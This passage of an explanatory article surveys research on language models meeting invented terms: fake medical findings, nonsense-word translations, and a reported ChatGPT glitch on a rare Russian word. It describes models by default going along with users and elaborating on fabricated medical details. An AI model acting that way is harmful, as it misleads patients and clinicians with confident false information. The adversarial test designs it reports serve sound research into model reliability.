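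Names that are easy to interpret can also mislead models. *Do "New Snow Tablets" Contain Snow?* (2025) reports that language models rely too much on the names of Chinese drugs when they identify the ingredients. Generic names in English also contain clues. For example, many drugs ending in "-olol" are beta blockers, which slow the heart. *What's in a Name?* (2026) studies how language models use such word parts as shortcuts. The shortcut may give the right class for a real drug whose name the model has never encountered, but it can also help the model confidently describe a drug that doesn't exist.

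### Invented terms in medical questions

*Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable to adversarial hallucination attacks* (Omar et al., 2025) tested six models on 300 medical cases, each containing one invented detail. The invented details included a blood test called "serum neurostatin" and a symptom called "cardiac spiral sign", according to HealthDay's *AI Chatbots Easily Misled by Fake Medical Info*. Each model answered every case under three conditions, for a total of 5,400 answers, and the researchers counted an answer as a hallucination if it elaborated on the invented detail.

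| Condition | Average of six models | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Default settings | 66% | 53% |
| With a warning in the prompt | 44% | 23% |

GPT-4o did best of the six models and a version of DeepSeek did worst, with a hallucination rate of over 80 percent, according to Medical Economics (2025). The warning was a one-line reminder that the input might contain inaccuracies. Setting the temperature to 0 did not significantly reduce hallucinations, so random word choice was not their main cause.

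A one-line warning can't teach a model which blood tests exist. If GPT-4o could avoid 30 of its 53 errors per 100 cases after the warning, it must already have been able to treat many of the invented terms as doubtful. By default, it apparently went along with the user. Mount Sinai's *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds*, from the hospital system where the team works, presents the warning's effect as encouraging. But a warning could also make a model doubt real terms that happen to be rare. The reported error rates don't measure this, so testing for it would mean adding real but obscure blood tests to the same cases.

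The figures also do not show that the strangeness of the word matters. A model may accept a false claim just as readily when a user states it in everyday words. Describing an impossible finding in plain language and comparing the results could separate the effect of the strange word from that of the false claim.

Allaf and Ozcan (2026), in *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, ran a similar test in orthodontics. They put 100 questions to five models (GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3) without web search. In 45 of the questions, they included something invented, such as a bracket system or a method of measuring the skull. The table shows how many answers could, by their definition, have changed a patient's treatment for the worse.

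| Kind of question | Answers | Clinically consequential errors |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing invented | 275 | 5 (1.8%) |
| Invented detail in a realistic question | 125 | 31 (24.8%) |
| Invented thing as the subject | 100 | 29 (29.0%) |

The first row differs from the others partly because, under the scoring rules, the most common type of error could only count on questions with an invented element. The second and third rows are more useful because they show that it made little difference whether the invented term was the main subject of the question or appeared among real ones. The models therefore also failed when only part of the question depended on the invented term.

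The models differed more in how often they expressed doubt. On the questions with invented elements, Claude Opus 4.5 hedged in 42.2 percent of its answers and Llama 3.3 in 8.9 percent. A program identified hedging by searching for 36 patterns of cautious wording, so these figures depend on how each model phrases its doubts.

Allaf and Ozcan found at least one hallucination in 89.8 percent of all answers. The figure is this high mainly because they counted as a hallucination every reference that their program failed to verify, so it is weak evidence about invented words. They collected the answers in May and June 2026 from models that were no longer the newest, so current models may do better, especially if they can search the web.

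### Nonsense words that models can interpret

In other cases, language models cope well with words they have never seen. Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *The unreasonable effectiveness of pattern matching*, replaced most of the content words in a text with random, pronounceable strings and asked models to translate the result into normal English. They kept the word order, the small grammatical words and endings such as "-ed". One passage began "In the Staught Splunk, sprarb phlaint has phlol over any bredge strith's phlaint", and Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly recovered the statement that federal law in the United States takes priority over state law.

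The passage came from a published paper, so the model might have recognized it, and Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas also used texts too recent to be in the training data. One was a sports report, tested on the day it appeared, about a player who "dwoiseed 88 plonges for 884 spelchs". Gemini correctly turned this into "had 88 receptions for 884 yards". The numbers were still in the text, and together with the sentence pattern they fit little besides American football. But Gemini named the wrong teams and changed seven years of "relative mediocrity" to "steady growth".

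Another recent text was a Reddit question about a Dutch food. OpenAI's o3 translated it twice, the second time with the word "Netherlands" restored.

| | Original | All names replaced | "Netherlands" restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food | Breakfast bacon | The flavouring MSG | Smoked beef |
| Place | Netherlands | United States | Netherlands |
| Where the writer searched | English and Dutch sources | Google and Wikipedia | English and Dutch sources |
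| What the package says | Smoked, "heat thoroughly" | "Seasoning" | Smoked |

One familiar word changed the interpretation of the whole text. Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas consider the kind of meat the only substantive error in the last version. But that version also no longer includes the instruction to heat the food, which matters most for answering the writer's question about whether it was safe to eat raw.

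The examples are illustrations, and a full account of the experiments is still to come. For 150 other passages of about 250 words, the researchers compared the originals and translations using embeddings of the whole texts. This method can give a high score to a translation that has the right topic but the wrong details. Still, the examples show that a language model can keep track of a text despite unfamiliar words. The Estonian–English translation model, by contrast, turned a sentence about unfamiliar fish into one about a silver thread and a candle.

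Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas tested language models on *The Gostak*, a text adventure game written in an invented vocabulary. Models without web access could not define the game's words in isolation. After ten minutes of play, one model had worked out that "dape" meant a valid command from the game's reply to several failed attempts, "That's not a dape I recognise".

In the nonsense texts, each invented word had to fit the surrounding grammar, numbers and other uses of the same word. A question about Michael Batkin's sport contains no such constraints. It shows that Batkin plays something, but nothing in it favours chess over tennis.

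The medical cases resemble the nonsense texts more than their results suggest. If a doctor writes that a patient's serum neurostatin is raised, the context shows that neurostatin is a substance in the blood and that the result may indicate disease. A model can infer a plausible meaning from this, just as it did for "plonges". But the researchers had asked for a reconstruction of the sports report, which had an original text, whereas the user asking about the blood test wanted facts and there was nothing to recover. Filling a gap therefore counts as comprehension in one experiment and as hallucination in the other, which may be why a warning in the prompt helps so much.

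### A Russian word and a failed translation

In autumn 2026 a user of the social network X reported that a Russian word had broken ChatGPT. At a doctor's appointment, she had asked it to translate into Serbian a sentence containing "полупозвонок" (hemivertebra, a malformed vertebra), and by her account it "hissed" at her for three screens. The post spread widely, but when a journalist tried the word on his own phone for androidinsider.ru's *Нашли слово, которое ломает ChatGPT на Android* (2026), he got a normal translation.

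The journalist suggested glitch tokens as the cause but did not test this. The word is rare, but it combines the ordinary Russian elements "полу" ("half") and "позвонок" ("vertebra"). A vocabulary built by frequency is unlikely to contain the whole word as one token. His explanation would therefore require one of the pieces to be badly learned, which anyone with access to the tokenizer could check. He also mentioned that in February 2024 ChatGPT gave many users incoherent text in a mixture of languages, so a general fault in the service could also be the cause.

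If the post is accurate, ChatGPT produced nonsense once on a sentence with this word. This doesn't show that the word was responsible, because the user did not report how ChatGPT translated the same sentence with a more common word in its place. People also post striking failures rather than the many translations that went well.

The journalist's attempt is equally weak evidence, because it shows only that the word doesn't break every version of ChatGPT every time. If the failure occurred once in 1,000 attempts, a single try would not show it 99.9 percent of the time, and he would have needed about 3,000 tries for a 95 percent chance of seeing it. As he notes, he may also have had a different version of the model, or OpenAI may already have fixed the fault.

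A useful test would be to send the sentence many times to the same version of the model, each time in a new chat, and then do the same with "позвонок" in place of the rare word. If the model failed equally often on both sentences, the rare word would not be the cause. If it failed only on the original, the next step would be to test the word's pieces one at a time, as with suspected glitch tokens.
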